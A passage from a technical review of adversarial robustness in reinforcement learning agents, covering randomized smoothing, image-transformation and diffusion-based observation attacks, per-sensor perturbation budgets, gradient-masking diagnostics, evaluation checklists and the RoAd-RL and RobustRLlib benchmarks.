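| WocaR-DQN | 0.865 | 0.253 | 0.617 | 0.222 |

Smoothing made every agent play much worse without an attack and didn't improve any of them under attack. The smoothed RADIAL agent lost only 5% of its score under attack, but that score was already low. A certificate for such an agent can be correct but guarantee only that the agent will keep playing badly.

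The amount of noise may explain part of this result. *CROP* found that a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited nearly all the agents it tested on Pong. Sun, Gao and Weng used 0.1 for their own agent on Pong, which had a denoiser. If they gave the older agents the same noise, it was more than those agents could handle. Less noise would preserve more of the score but would also shrink the largest certifiable radius.

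S-DQN avoids most of this loss because its denoiser trains on noisy observations. Built on an ordinary DQN, it scored 0.989 without an attack and 0.818 under attack at ε = 0.01, where the original DQN scored 0. The unsmoothed RADIAL agent scored higher at that budget, with 0.947. At ε = 0.05, S-DQN scored 0.377 and RADIAL 0.210, but that budget is almost 13 times the one RADIAL was trained for.

For PPO agents, Sun, Gao and Weng found no significant difference between attacks that model the noise and ordinary attacks that ignore it, so they kept the ordinary ones. They also report that PPO agents tolerate Gaussian noise better than DQN agents. That may explain the result, because if noise barely changes a policy's output, the gradient is probably similar with or without it. Smoothing PPO agents after training did not help much. The lowest normalised reward under any attack rose from 0.132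 to 0.138 for plain PPO, but fell from 0.266 to 0.259 for SA-PPO trained with SGLD and from 0.342 to 0.280 for WocaR.

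## Attacks outside the perturbation set the defence was built for

Most robustness claims for Atari agents cover changes of at most 1/255 per pixel. Tilting a camera slightly changes many pixels by far more than that, though a person may hardly notice. Researchers have attacked robustly trained agents with changes of this kind, and most of the agents failed.

### Rotation, blur and brightness

In 2023, Korkmaz tested Atari agents with six simple changes to the picture:

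- **Brightness and contrast:** multiply every pixel by α and add β.
- **Blur:** replace each pixel with the median of the pixels around it.
- **Compression artefacts:** discard fine detail, as image compression does.
- **Rotation:** turn the picture by a few degrees.
- **Shift:** move the picture by one or two pixels.
- **Perspective:** move the corners by up to three pixels.

The attacker chooses one setting per game and applies it to every frame, without using the policy. The rotation was 3° in Pong and 1.4° in BankHeist, where it moves the corners of an 84 × 84 frame by about 1.5 pixels. The settings differ between games, so finding them probably took some trial runs on real agents.

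These changes are far larger than the perturbations used in training. Shifting a white object on a black background by one pixel changes pixels along its edge by up to 255 brightness levels, while the agents had trained against changes of one level.

Korkmaz measured how different the altered picture looks from the original using LPIPS, a distance designed to match human judgements of similarity. LPIPS passes both pictures through an image-recognition network and compares the activations in several layers. The six changes had distances between 0.014 and 0.251 in BankHeist and Pong. Perturbations from the Carlini–Wagner attack had distances of 0.066 in BankHeist and 0.613 in Pong.

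The table shows the average impact over ten runs, where 1 means that the agent lost everything it could lose.

| Change | BankHeist, SA-DDQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | BankHeist, ordinary | Pong, SA-DDQN | Pong, RADIAL | Pong, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
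| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

This table doesn't support Korkmaz's conclusion that ordinary training produces more robust agents than adversarial training. Apart from blur, every impact is at least 0.88, so the settings were strong enough to ruin every agent's performance. Only blur clearly separates the agents, and the defended SA-DDQN agent did better under it, losing almost nothing in BankHeist.

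Her better evidence comes from varying the strength of each change. In one comparison, adding a brightness β between 3.1 and 20 ruined the adversarially trained agent's performance and hardly affected the ordinary agent's. If β is on the 8-bit scale, as the other settings suggest, the adversarially trained agent failed when every pixel became about three levels brighter, which is only just outside its training budget. A developer could look for this weakness with an ordinary ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, without a new definition of robustness.

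In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated four of the changes on their own agents, using a rotation of 1° and a shift of one pixel. They included DMBP, a defence that reconstructs the true observation with a diffusion model before the agent acts. The table gives average scores.

| Change | Pong, DQN | Pong, SA-DQN | Pong, DMBP | Freeway, DQN | Freeway, SA-DQN | Freeway, DMBP |
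|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 27.2 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 | 18 | 27 | 33.2 |
| Rotation | −20 | −18 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 21 | 27.6 |
| Shift | −21 | −21 | 17.8 | 26 | 24 | 27.2 |

SA-DQN beat the ordinary DQN in five of the eight comparisons, tied one and lost two. Both studies found that this kind of training gives little protection against rotations and shifts in Pong, but their results differ on whether it makes agents worse than ordinary ones. The DMBP scores show that the altered pictures still contained enough information to play Pong well, so missing information does not explain SA-DQN's failure.

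### Do the weaknesses move to low spatial frequencies?

Korkmaz's 2023 study uses an idea from her paper of two years earlier, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, to explain the new failures. In the earlier paper, she computed the smallest perturbations that changed the chosen action for agents in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, and measured how much energy these perturbations had at each spatial frequency. Low frequencies are broad changes across the image, such as a brighter left half, and high ones are fine grain. The perturbations for SA-DDQN agents had a larger share of their energy at low frequencies than those for ordinary agents. She suggests that adversarially trained agents may be more sensitive to low frequencies.

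Training can change the spectrum of the smallest damaging perturbation without creating a new weakness. Suppose an ordinary agent changes its action under a fine-grained perturbation of length 0.1 or a broad one of length 0.5. Training raises the fine-grained threshold to 1 and leaves the broad one at 0.5. The smallest damaging perturbation is now broad, although the agent is no more sensitive to broad changes than before.

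The brightness comparison is more direct evidence, because adding the same amount to every pixel is a change at frequency zero. Other results fit the explanation poorly. SA-DDQN withstood the change in brightness and contrast slightly better than the ordinary agent in BankHeist, and Sun and colleagues found a much larger difference in the same direction in Pong. Blur ruined the RADIAL agent in BankHeist, even though it removes fine detail. Korkmaz also groups rotation with the high-frequency changes, and it ruined every defended agent she tested. The explanation may hold for some agents and some changes in brightness, but the evidence that it holds generally is weak. A direct test would add wave patterns of one frequency at a time and measure how strong each must be to lower the agent's return.

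The 2021 study also maps which pixels matter to an agent. Korkmaz set each pixel to zero in turn and recorded how much Q-value the agent lost by changing its action. In Pong, the losses were spread out as if about 2,500 pixels mattered equally for the ordinary agent and about four for SA-DDQN. But a pixel counts only if setting it to zero changes the action, so SA-DDQN's concentrated pattern may just mean that fewer pixels can change its action on their own.

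The smallest perturbations in that study stayed below 1/255 per pixel, so they were inside the perturbation set used in training. Korkmaz says that these perturbations overcame the certified defence within its certified bound. However, this result would contradict a certificate only if the agent's action changed in a certified frame. Certification rates vary widely between games, and Korkmaz trained her own agents, which may have had few certified frames.

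*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) compares an agent's sensitive directions over time. At each frame, the method computes the gradient that makes the chosen action less likely, then finds the single direction that best matches the gradients from all frames. Korkmaz reports that certified training leads to different unstable directions from ordinary training, with much larger swings over time. Because the method uses only the gradient at the true observation, it doesn't show how far an attacker would have to move the observation or how much reward the agent would lose.

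### Plausible but false observations

Rotating a picture leaves the ball in the same place relative to the paddles, but Sun and colleagues' SHIFT attack can move the ball or remove a pedestrian from a simulated car's view.

The attacker first records play in the unattacked environment and trains two networks. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a plausible next frame, given the previous four frames and actions. An autoencoder learns to compress and reproduce normal frames, so it reproduces unusual ones badly. During the attack, SHIFT creates each false frame as follows:

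1. Start with a frame of random noise.
2. Predict the finished frame ŝ and compute the gradient of Q(s, π(ŝ)), the value in the true state s of the action the agent would take. Change the noisy frame to lower this value.
3. Use the diffusion model to remove some of the noise.
4. Adjust the frame so that the autoencoder reproduces it better.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until five rounds are complete.

A frame takes about 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.02 for PGD with ten steps.

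SHIFT-O gives the diffusion model the true history, so the false frame resembles the real scene with some details changed. SHIFT-I gives the model the false frames the agent has already seen, so together the frames form a consistent imaginary episode. In the driving example, SHIFT-O hides the pedestrian at a crossing, while SHIFT-I makes it look as if the car has already passed the crossing.

SHIFT is a white-box attack. The attacker needs the victim's policy and Q-function, any defence that runs alongside them, and the true state at every step. Sun and colleagues call it "policy-agnostic" because the same diffusion model works for every victim in an environment.

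SHIFT was tested on SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and three newer defences: CAR-DQN, which trains on the largest error in the Q-values, and DP-DQN and DMBP, which clean up observations with diffusion models. The tests did not include RADIAL or SA-PPO. The table gives average scores over ten runs, with SHIFT attacking either every step or at most 25% of them. Without an attack, the ordinary DQN scored 21.0 in Pong and 34.1 in Freeway.

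| Agent | Pong, O, every step | Pong, O, 25% | Freeway, O, every step | Freeway, O, 25% | Freeway, I, every step | Freeway, I, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 1.2 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 27.6 | 19.4 | 19.6 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 20.8 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −20.0 | 10.2 | 20.8 | 15.0 | 17.2 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −9.2 | 21.8 | 28.0 | 10.6 | 7.4 |
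| DMBP | −14.0 | −9.8 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 19.2 | 14.6 |

Under SHIFT-I, every agent scored −20 or lower in Pong. In Freeway, the defended agents kept more of their score, but some of those points may have required little skill, because an agent that ignores the screen and always walks up will still cross the road sometimes.

SHIFT chooses which steps to attack using WocaR's state weights, the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. The effect of SHIFT-O's attack frequency depended on the game. In Pong, attacking a quarter of the steps was enough to defeat SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN. In the shooting game Doom, five of the six agents still scored between 55 and 65 at that frequency, compared with 75 for the unattacked DQN. When SHIFT-O attacked every step, all six scored below −100.

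The attack frequency means something different for SHIFT-I. Between attacks, it keeps showing frames from the imaginary episode and omits only the push towards bad actions in step 2. The agent therefore sees false frames throughout, even at a nominal 25%. In Freeway, the lower frequency did more damage to DMBP, which scored 14.6, compared with 19.2 at the higher frequency.

Much of the damage from SHIFT-I may therefore come from cutting the agent off from the real game, since no policy can return a ball whose position it never sees. A useful control would be to show agents the imaginary episode without pushing them towards bad actions. If they did equally badly, their scores under SHIFT-I would be a poor measure of robustness.

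SHIFT-O is more informative because its frames remain close to the true ones. Against DP-DQN in Freeway, their average LPIPS distance was 0.0008, compared with 0.0018 for PGD with a budget of 1/255. They are still almost certainly outside the perturbation set used in training, because moving or erasing even a small object changes some pixels by many brightness levels. PGD makes slight changes to many pixels, so its frames can be farther from the true ones in LPIPS even though they are closer in the ℓ∞ norm.

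PGD with a budget of 15/255 reduced DP-DQN's Freeway score only to 29.0, while SHIFT-O reduced it to 21.8. Sun and colleagues say this is because PGD does not change what the image means, so the denoiser can remove the perturbation. This is plausible, but long chains of denoising can also spoil an attacker's gradients, and a PGD attack that ignores the denoiser may fail for that reason. The two attacks differ in perturbation set and search method, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

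### Different budgets for different sensors

A single ℓ∞ radius also hides differences in how much an error in each sensor reading affects the agent's reward. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) added constant errors to one reading at a time for an ordinary PPO agent on Hopper. An error of 0.4 in the torso's angle left the reward at 3,584, compared with 3,548 without any error, but the same error in the torso's angular velocity reduced it to 415.

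Their method, PD-NUUS, gives each reading i its own budget rᵢ(s), which also depends on the state. The goal is the largest set of budgets for which no attack can reduce the discounted return by more than a chosen tolerance β. An exact solution is impractical, so Chen and colleagues use an approximation:

rᵢ(s) = (κ − |gᵢ(s)|) / Mᵢ(s).

Here gᵢ measures how quickly the expected advantage of the agent's actions changes with reading i, and Mᵢ approximates how sharply that rate changes. Mᵢ also includes a penalty for large changes in the policy's output. The constant κ depends on β and on episodes without an attack. If κ = 0.1 and gᵢ = 0.02, a reading with Mᵢ = 1 gets a budget of 0.08, while one with Mᵢ = 4 gets 0.02.

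Chen and colleagues trained four agents per method on each of three robots and attacked them with random noise, the critic attack, MAD and PA-AD. The table gives the largest average loss of discounted return on Hopper under any of the four attacks. Without an attack, returns were between 256 and 269.

| Agent | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.20 | β = 20 | β = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
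| PPO | 52.0 | 162.3 | 168.9 | 198.5 | 2.7 | 21.0 |
| SA-PPO (SGLD) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 28.4 | 14.6 | 30.8 |
| ATLA-PPO | 17.3 | 78.7 | 103.0 | 136.8 | 24.5 | 127.7 |
| WocaR-PPO | 1.2 | 10.6 | 25.7 | 151.7 | 9.3 | 21.7 |

WocaR-PPO looks much more robust than ATLA-PPO at ε = 0.15 but loses more at 0.20, a reversal that an evaluation at one radius would miss. The PD-NUUS budgets show that SA-PPO tolerates larger errors than the other agents in nearly every reading on Hopper, so its advantage does not come from just one or two sensors. All three defended agents had wider budgets than plain PPO in nearly every reading.

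The β columns don't give a valid ranking of the agents, because each agent has its own perturbation set. Plain PPO loses little in these columns because its budgets are small. β also does not guarantee a limit on the loss. The largest loss stayed within β in 37 of 48 tests, but ATLA-PPO on Hopper lost more than three times the tolerance of 40. With a stronger penalty on changes in the policy, that agent lost 17.7. Chen and colleagues tune this penalty separately for each method and robot, which also affects the sizes of the budgets.

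Discounted return can understate how much episode reward an agent loses under attack. With γ = 0.99, a reward at step 300 counts for only 5% of its value, so a robot that earns a steady reward but falls at step 300 of 1,000 loses 70% of its episode reward but only about 5% of its discounted return. On Hopper, PA-AD attacks with β = 40 reduced SA-PPO's discounted return by about 12% but its episode reward by 63%, from 3,203 to 1,198. Episode reward dropped by 71% for ATLA-PPO and 50% for WocaR-PPO. The small losses in the ε columns may come with similar drops in episode reward.

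These attacks also went beyond the perturbation set usually used in training. At β = 40, about 7.5% of SA-PPO's budgets reached the upper limit of 2.5, which is 33 times the usual budget of 0.075 for Hopper.

### What should "robust" mean?

Korkmaz argues that an agent that fails under a slight rotation should not be called robust, even if it has a certificate. The ℓ∞ ball was supposed to represent changes that people would not notice, and a slight rotation may also go unnoticed. Rotations can also happen by accident, without an attacker computing a perturbation for every frame. In her view, work on robust training was "misdirected" because it improved resistance to one kind of change at the expense of others.

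Defenders can reply that these attacks fall outside what they claimed. Zhang and colleagues state their theorem and certificates for a perturbation set B(s), and the set they used for Atari does not include rotated frames, so the effect of rotating a frame cannot disprove either. The ordinary agents in Korkmaz's table also failed, so the failures do not show that the defence was useless.

This reply defends the certificates better than it defends how researchers describe them. Zhang and colleagues cited natural measurement errors as well as deliberate attacks as motivation for their work. A reader who sees only the phrase "robust agent" may reasonably expect the agent to tolerate a tilted camera.

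The critics' case also has a weak point, because many of their changes are easier to notice than perturbations inside the perturbation set used in training. In Freeway, Sun and colleagues measured an LPIPS distance of 0.0351 for a 1° rotation, about 20 times the distance for PGD at 1/255. They also say that people can easily see the 3° rotation that Korkmaz used in Pong. In Riverraid, Korkmaz's change in brightness and contrast multiplies each pixel by 2.4 and subtracts 275, which turns every pixel below 115 on the 8-bit scale black.

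A broader definition of robustness would still need a perturbation set. If that set included every image SHIFT-I can show an agent, no agent that depends on its observations could count as robust. It is more accurate to call an agent "robust to changes of up to 1/255 per pixel" than simply "robust", and to report tests on rotations, brightness changes and false objects separately.

| Result | Claim it counts against | Claim it leaves standing |
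|---|---|---|
| Rotations, shifts and perspective changes ruin SA-DDQN and RADIAL | These agents tolerate small visual changes in general | They keep their reward within 1/255 |
| Slight brightening ruins one adversarially trained agent but not an ordinary one | Robust training has no cost outside its budget | That agent is robust within its budget |
| Perturbations below 1/255 change SA-DDQN's action | No observation in the set changes these agents' actions | Certified actions cannot change, and reward may survive |
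| SHIFT-O lowers the scores of DP-DQN and DMBP | Denoising protects agents from realistic false frames | Denoising helps against noise and simple image changes |
| Robots' losses vary by sensor and jump as ε grows | One radius is enough to compare defences | Rewards measured at a stated ε |

Failures outside the perturbation set used in training are not evidence of gradient masking, which hides damaging observations within the budget from gradient-based attacks. A rotated frame can defeat an agent even if that set contains no damaging observations. PGD at 1/255 would then have failed because there was nothing to find. SHIFT and PA-AD also follow the victim's gradients, so their success suggests that those gradients were still useful to an attacker.

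One more experiment could turn the brightness result into evidence about gradients. Brightening every pixel by 3.1 levels stays inside an ℓ∞ ball of 4/255, so that ball contains observations that ruin the agent's performance. If PGD with a budget of 4/255 left the same agent's score intact, the attack would have missed those observations. Repeating it with a different objective and with another model's gradients would then help show whether gradient masking caused the failure.

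## What a sufficient test includes, and what published tests included

When an attack fails, either the agent resisted it or the attack was broken. Researchers who study image classifiers have collected symptoms of broken attacks. Athalye and colleagues list five but warn that these may miss some cases. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) has a longer checklist. Every item on it would have exposed a flaw in some earlier evaluation, but the items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a good test.

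These symptoms need some adjustment for agents. An attack on a classifier succeeds when one decision changes, which is close to what the attack's loss measures. An attack on an agent raises a loss at each step, but the evaluator measures the return over a whole episode. An attack that optimizes a poorly chosen loss perfectly can therefore reduce the return less than one that optimizes a better loss imperfectly. Evaluators should check each symptom first on the attack's loss at single observations, where the reasoning about classifiers still holds, and then on the return.

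### A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one

If a black-box attack beats a white-box attack on a classifier, that strongly suggests gradient masking, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. With an agent, it suggests masking only if both attacks have the same objective. SA-RL can beat MAD because SA-RL optimizes over the whole episode, and in JamesBond a fixed pattern beat a white-box attack because the pattern kept pushing the agent towards the same bad action. The black-box attack may also have been tuned more.

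A small gap between accuracy under gradient-based and gradient-free attacks is little evidence of masked gradients, even when both attacks optimize the same objective. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested a classifier trained on PGD attacks. The classifier kept 38% accuracy under PGD and 36% under a gradient-free attack, but Gomes did not classify it as having masked gradients.

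### One gradient step does more damage than many

PGD should normally reach at least as high a loss as FGSM. But in *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), FGSM did more damage than ten-step PGD to an undefended DQN agent in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Averaged over budgets up to 0.05, the agent kept 79% of its normal score under FGSM and 85% under PGD.

Mohan and colleagues suggest that a single step is enough to push the observation into a region where the agent acts differently. This explains why FGSM works, but not why PGD does worse. A more likely reason is PGD's step size, which is a tenth of the budget. FGSM always uses the full ε, but PGD falls short of it if the gradient's sign changes between steps. Alternatively, PGD may have reached a higher loss but caused less harmful actions, or the gap may be due to chance, since it comes from one trained agent. Comparing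 the two attacks' losses at the same observations would show whether PGD reached a lower loss than FGSM, and rerunning PGD with larger steps would show whether the step size was the cause.

### Random search finds damage that gradients miss

With a classifier, the evaluator can draw 100,000 random points from the ball around an image, and a single misclassification shows that the gradient attack missed an adversarial example. Random noise during an episode is a much weaker search, because the agent sees only one draw per step. To match the classifier test, the evaluator would have to hold the true state fixed, try thousands of false observations and keep the one with the highest loss.

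Return also reflects failures that are rare at any single step. If one random draw in 1,000 makes a robot fall, the robot will fall in 63% of episodes that last 1,000 steps. But a search with 100 draws at a single state would miss the problem about 90% of the time.

Random noise can do more damage than a gradient attack that has the wrong objective. For example, it damaged Zhang and Chen's SA-PPO agent for Hopper more than the critic attack did. But a random search that finds nothing is weak evidence of robustness, especially when the observation has many coordinates and a perturbation must change them in a coordinated way to do damage.

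### Reward survives an unlimited budget

An attacker with no limit on perturbation size can turn any image plain grey, so a classifier should then do no better than guessing. But an agent may still earn reward without any information. For example, the coin-flipping policy in Zhang and colleagues' toy example earns the same reward under every adversary.

A better reference point is the agent's reward when it sees the same recorded observation at every step. The evaluator can try many recorded observations and keep the one that lowers the reward most. An attack with no limit on perturbation size could also show the agent that observation, so if the attack leaves the agent with more reward than the reference, either its search is poor or its objective is wrong. MAD could fail this test even with perfect gradients, because the largest change in action may not be the one that lowers the reward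 most.

In *RoAd-RL*, a PPO agent for a simulated motorway scored exactly 1.000 times its normal reward under every attack, with or without each defence. One of those defences reduced another agent's score on the same road to about 0.16. A policy that takes the same action whatever it observes would produce the PPO agent's scores, so comparing an agent only with its own normal reward can make it look robust when it is ignoring its observations. Showing the PPO agent a constant observation would test whether it does this.

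### A test in order of cost

Before testing a defended agent, the evaluator should run the same attacks on an ordinary agent trained with the same algorithm. An attack that fails there needs repair first. The cheapest tests then come first:

1. **Random noise of matched size.** This should include noise that moves every coordinate by exactly ε, up or down at random. If the reward collapses, the agent is not robust at that budget. If it survives, the test rules out only extreme sensitivity to random errors.
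2. **PGD with restarts and several losses.** *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends at least ten random starting points and enough steps that doubling the number makes no difference. In a game, the attacker can lower the logit of the chosen action, then aim for each of the other actions in turn. On a robot, the attacker can run MAD and Robust Sarsa. This step rules out an unlucky start, too short a search and some poor objectives. It can't rule out masking, because every run uses the victim's gradients.
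3. **A sweep over ε.** The budget should grow until the reward falls to that of an agent shown a constant observation. If it never does, the attack is broken or has the wrong objective. If the reward rises with ε, the evaluator should reuse the attack that worked best at a smaller budget, since its perturbations are still allowed. A sweep also reveals agents that fail just outside their training budget, but it can't show that the attack found the worst case inside it.
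4. **Transfer from several surrogates.** These should include ordinary agents, robustly trained agents and an imitator of the victim. The attacker can also look for perturbations that fool several surrogates at once, which transfer better between classifiers. Failure rules out only the weaknesses that the victim shares with these surrogates.
5. **A gradient-free query attack.** The attacker works from the victim's outputs, so a bad surrogate can't explain a failure. This step can rule out many forms of masking, but it may keep the same weak objective as PGD.
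6. **Learned adversaries.** The evaluator trains SA-RL and PA-AD with many settings and reruns the most damaging adversary on new episodes. This step can rule out explanations that depend on the attacker's failure to plan ahead, provided the adversaries trained well.

A valid certificate makes it unnecessary to search further for attacks wherever it applies. If it covers only some of the agent's actions, the rest still have to be tested with attacks.

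### How a query attack works

One common query attack, SPSA, estimates a gradient from pairs of outputs. For a loss J, the attacker picks a vector v whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, and computes

g ≈ [J(ŝ + cv) − J(ŝ − cv)] / (2c) × v.

The attacker averages this over many random vectors, takes a step in the resulting direction and projects the observation back into B(s). SPSA can fail if the distance c is too small. For example, the policy σ(40(0.5 − s)) has a computed gradient of exactly zero at s = 0. With c = 0.01, both outputs round to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so SPSA fails just as FGSM does. With c = 0.3, the outputs are 0.99966 and 1, and their difference gives the attacker the right direction to step.

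All the queries for one time step must use the same true state. With 256 random vectors, two outputs per vector, and 15 attack steps, the attacker needs 7,680 outputs for each observation, or 7.7 million for an episode of 1,000 time steps. A computer can run these in batches, but a moving robot cannot pause while they run. If the agent has a memory, the evaluator must restore it before every query, or the queries will change how the agent acts.

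Some query attacks need only the agent's chosen action, which makes them useful when the agent hides or rounds its action probabilities. One of these, the Boundary Attack, starts from an observation that already changes the action, then moves it closer to the true observation while keeping the action different. It suits games better than robots because robots' actions are continuous, so the evaluator would first have to decide how large a change in action counts as a successful attack.

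Randomness can also defeat a query attack. If a smoothed agent draws fresh noise for every query, the difference between two outputs may come mostly from the noise. The evaluator can reduce this problem by averaging many outputs. The evaluator can also fix the noise, confirm that the attack works, and then turn the randomness back on.

Agreement between PGD and a query attack does not show that a defence is robust. Gomes compared the two attacks on classifiers, using the stronger AutoAttack as a reference. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

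| Defence | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| Gradient clipping | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% |

For the first two defences, PGD and SPSA gave similar estimates of robustness, both far too high. With gradient clipping, which limits the size of the updates during training, SPSA did worse than PGD, which had itself missed damaging images. An evaluator who checked only whether a black-box attack beat PGD would have found almost nothing wrong with any of these defences.

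### Telling masking from a weak objective

To tell the two explanations apart, the evaluator needs both the return and the loss that each attack reached. The evaluator can save a few hundred true observations from episodes without an attack. At each observation, the evaluator runs a gradient attack and a gradient-free attack with the same loss and the same B(s), and checks that every perturbation stays inside B(s). The evaluator then runs each attack over full episodes to measure how much it lowers the return.

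| Loss at the saved observations | Return | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-free attack reaches a clearly higher loss | Gradient-free attack does more damage | The gradient search failed |
| Gradient-free attack reaches a clearly higher loss | Neither attack does much damage | The gradient search failed, but what it missed was harmless |
| Gradient attack does as well or better | An attack with another objective does more damage | The objective was weak |
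| Both reach about the same loss | No attack does much damage | No sign of either problem |

A gradient search can fail because of poor settings as well as masking, so the evaluator should first try more steps, larger steps and new starting points. If these close the gap, the original settings were poor. Masking is the better explanation if the gap closes only when the attacker changes how the gradient is computed, for example by using logits, or if it does not close at all.

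Suppose a robot earns a reward of 4,500 under MAD and 1,000 under a learned adversary, and MAD shifts its mean action by 0.5 standard deviations. If a query search also finds no shift above 0.5, MAD probably maximised its objective, but maximising the action shift was a poor way to lower the reward. If the query search finds shifts of 2 standard deviations that make the robot fall, MAD's gradient-based search failed to find them. Both problems can affect the same agent, so finding one does not rule out the other.

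### What the original papers ran

The table covers the papers that introduced SA-PPO, RADIAL, WocaR and ATLA.

| Defence | Attacks using the victim's gradients | Transfer attack | Query attack | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO and SA-DQN | Critic attack, MAD and Robust Sarsa on robots; PGD on Atari | No | No | No |
| RADIAL, Atari agents | PGD | No | No | No |
| WocaR | MAD and Robust Sarsa on robots; FGSM and PGD on Atari | No | No | Yes |
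| ATLA | Critic attack, MAD and Robust Sarsa | Snooping, with an imitator | No | SA-RL |

The SA-PPO, WocaR and ATLA papers also tested their robots with random noise. Only the ATLA paper included a transfer attack, with one kind of surrogate. SA-PPO trained with SGLD still lacks a direct transfer test.

Later evaluations filled one gap by running SA-RL, which does not use the victim's gradients, on robots trained with SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR. Transfer attacks on RADIAL and WocaR still appear to be missing. A query attack on these agents may have been published elsewhere, but the main evaluations relied on gradient attacks and learned adversaries.

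The gap matters more for Atari because SA-RL would have to learn a perturbation for thousands of pixels, and PA-AD follows the victim's gradients. Certificates make up for this in some games, such as RoadRunner for RADIAL-DQN. SA-DQN has a much weaker certificate in that game, and it scored 44,300 under PGD but 0 in the greedy worst-case calculation. A query attack with perturbations of at most 1/255 could help show which score is misleading.

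### Reporting choices that change the result

For classifiers, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends finding the most damaging attack on each image and then averaging over images. This is stricter than averaging each attack's results and reporting the lowest average, because different attacks may work on different images.

Applying this rule to single episodes can make an agent look worse than it is. Suppose six attacks have no effect, and the agent's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The reward averages about 50 under each attack, but picking the lowest of the six rewards for each episode gives an average of about 14. The evaluator should repeat each attack several times from every starting state, average the repeats, and then take the lowest average for each state. The evaluator still needs new episodes to check the chosen attacks.

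The choice of which trained agent to report can affect the result as much as the choice of attack. Zhang and Chen reported the median of 21 agents, whereas Andam and colleagues reported the agent that did best under attack. If rewards under attack follow a normal distribution, the best of 21 agents will on average score about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so reporting the best agent favours methods whose results vary more between training runs.

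The median can hide fragile agents. If 11 of 21 agents keep a reward of 3,000 under attack and the other 10 keep 500, the median is 3,000, but someone who trains a single agent would have almost an even chance of getting a fragile one. Reporting every agent's result, or at least the lower quartile, would reveal the low rewards.

The standard deviations beside most published rewards describe episodes of one agent, so they are little help in comparing training methods. Suppose the average rewards of agents trained with the same method have a standard deviation of 800 points. If two methods are equally good, the difference between one agent from each has a standard deviation of about 1,130 points, however many episodes each agent plays. Averaging 21 agents per method reduces this to about 250. The attacks also have random seeds, and learned adversaries may need several runs with the same settings.

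### RoAd-RL

*RoAd-RL* is a software library that lets researchers combine a trained agent with any of the library's attacks and defences. Its attacks include FGSM, PGD and JSMA, which changes only the few readings that most influence the agent's output. Its seven defences alter the observation before the agent sees it, for example by averaging the last three observations or by adding noise. The benchmark includes no transfer attacks or robustly trained agents, and *RoAd-RL* leaves black-box attacks and adversarial training to future work.

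Mohan and colleagues tested DQN, PPO and SAC, a method often used for continuous control, on LunarLander and motorway driving. The table gives some of their LunarLander results for attack budgets (ε) up to 0.05. They measured the area under the curve of reward against ε and divided it by the area without an attack, so 1 means no loss of reward.

| Agent and attack | No defence | Averaged observations | Outlier clipping | Attack detector |
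|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| DQN, PGD | 0.848 | 0.871 | −0.467 | −2.019 |
| SAC, FGSM | 0.967 | 0.970 | −0.862 | −0.633 |
| SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | −0.846 | −0.634 |

Outlier clipping and the detector did far more harm than the attacks. Averaging the observations helped the SAC agent under PGD, but the library gives the attack access to the policy and not to the defence. An attacker who accounts for the averaging might undo much of the gain, as noise-aware attacks did with smoothed agents.

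The area score can also hide a sudden loss of reward. An agent that keeps its full reward up to ε = 0.025 and falls to zero at 0.05 would still score 0.75, because the library measures nothing between those two points and the curve slopes down gradually. A score above 1 doesn't prove robustness either. The PPO agent for LunarLander scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under the three attacks, which Mohan and colleagues attribute to a weak policy that sometimes benefits from small disturbances.

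### RobustRLlib

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers robustness more broadly. The library contains six standard algorithms and 17 robust ones, including ATLA and ATLA with the SA penalty, but not RADIAL, WocaR or SA-PPO on its own. Most of its tests change the environment or the agent's actions. The main comparison has 220 settings, such as altered gravity, friction or motor strength, and none changes the observation.

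Robust methods outscored standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level of disturbance and by 5.1 at the strongest, on a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores for each task. This result does not show how the methods perform under observation attacks. Chen and colleagues also found that a method's intended use did not reliably predict where it would do best. For example, ATLA with the SA penalty, designed for false observations, scored highest among the online methods under both observation and action changes.

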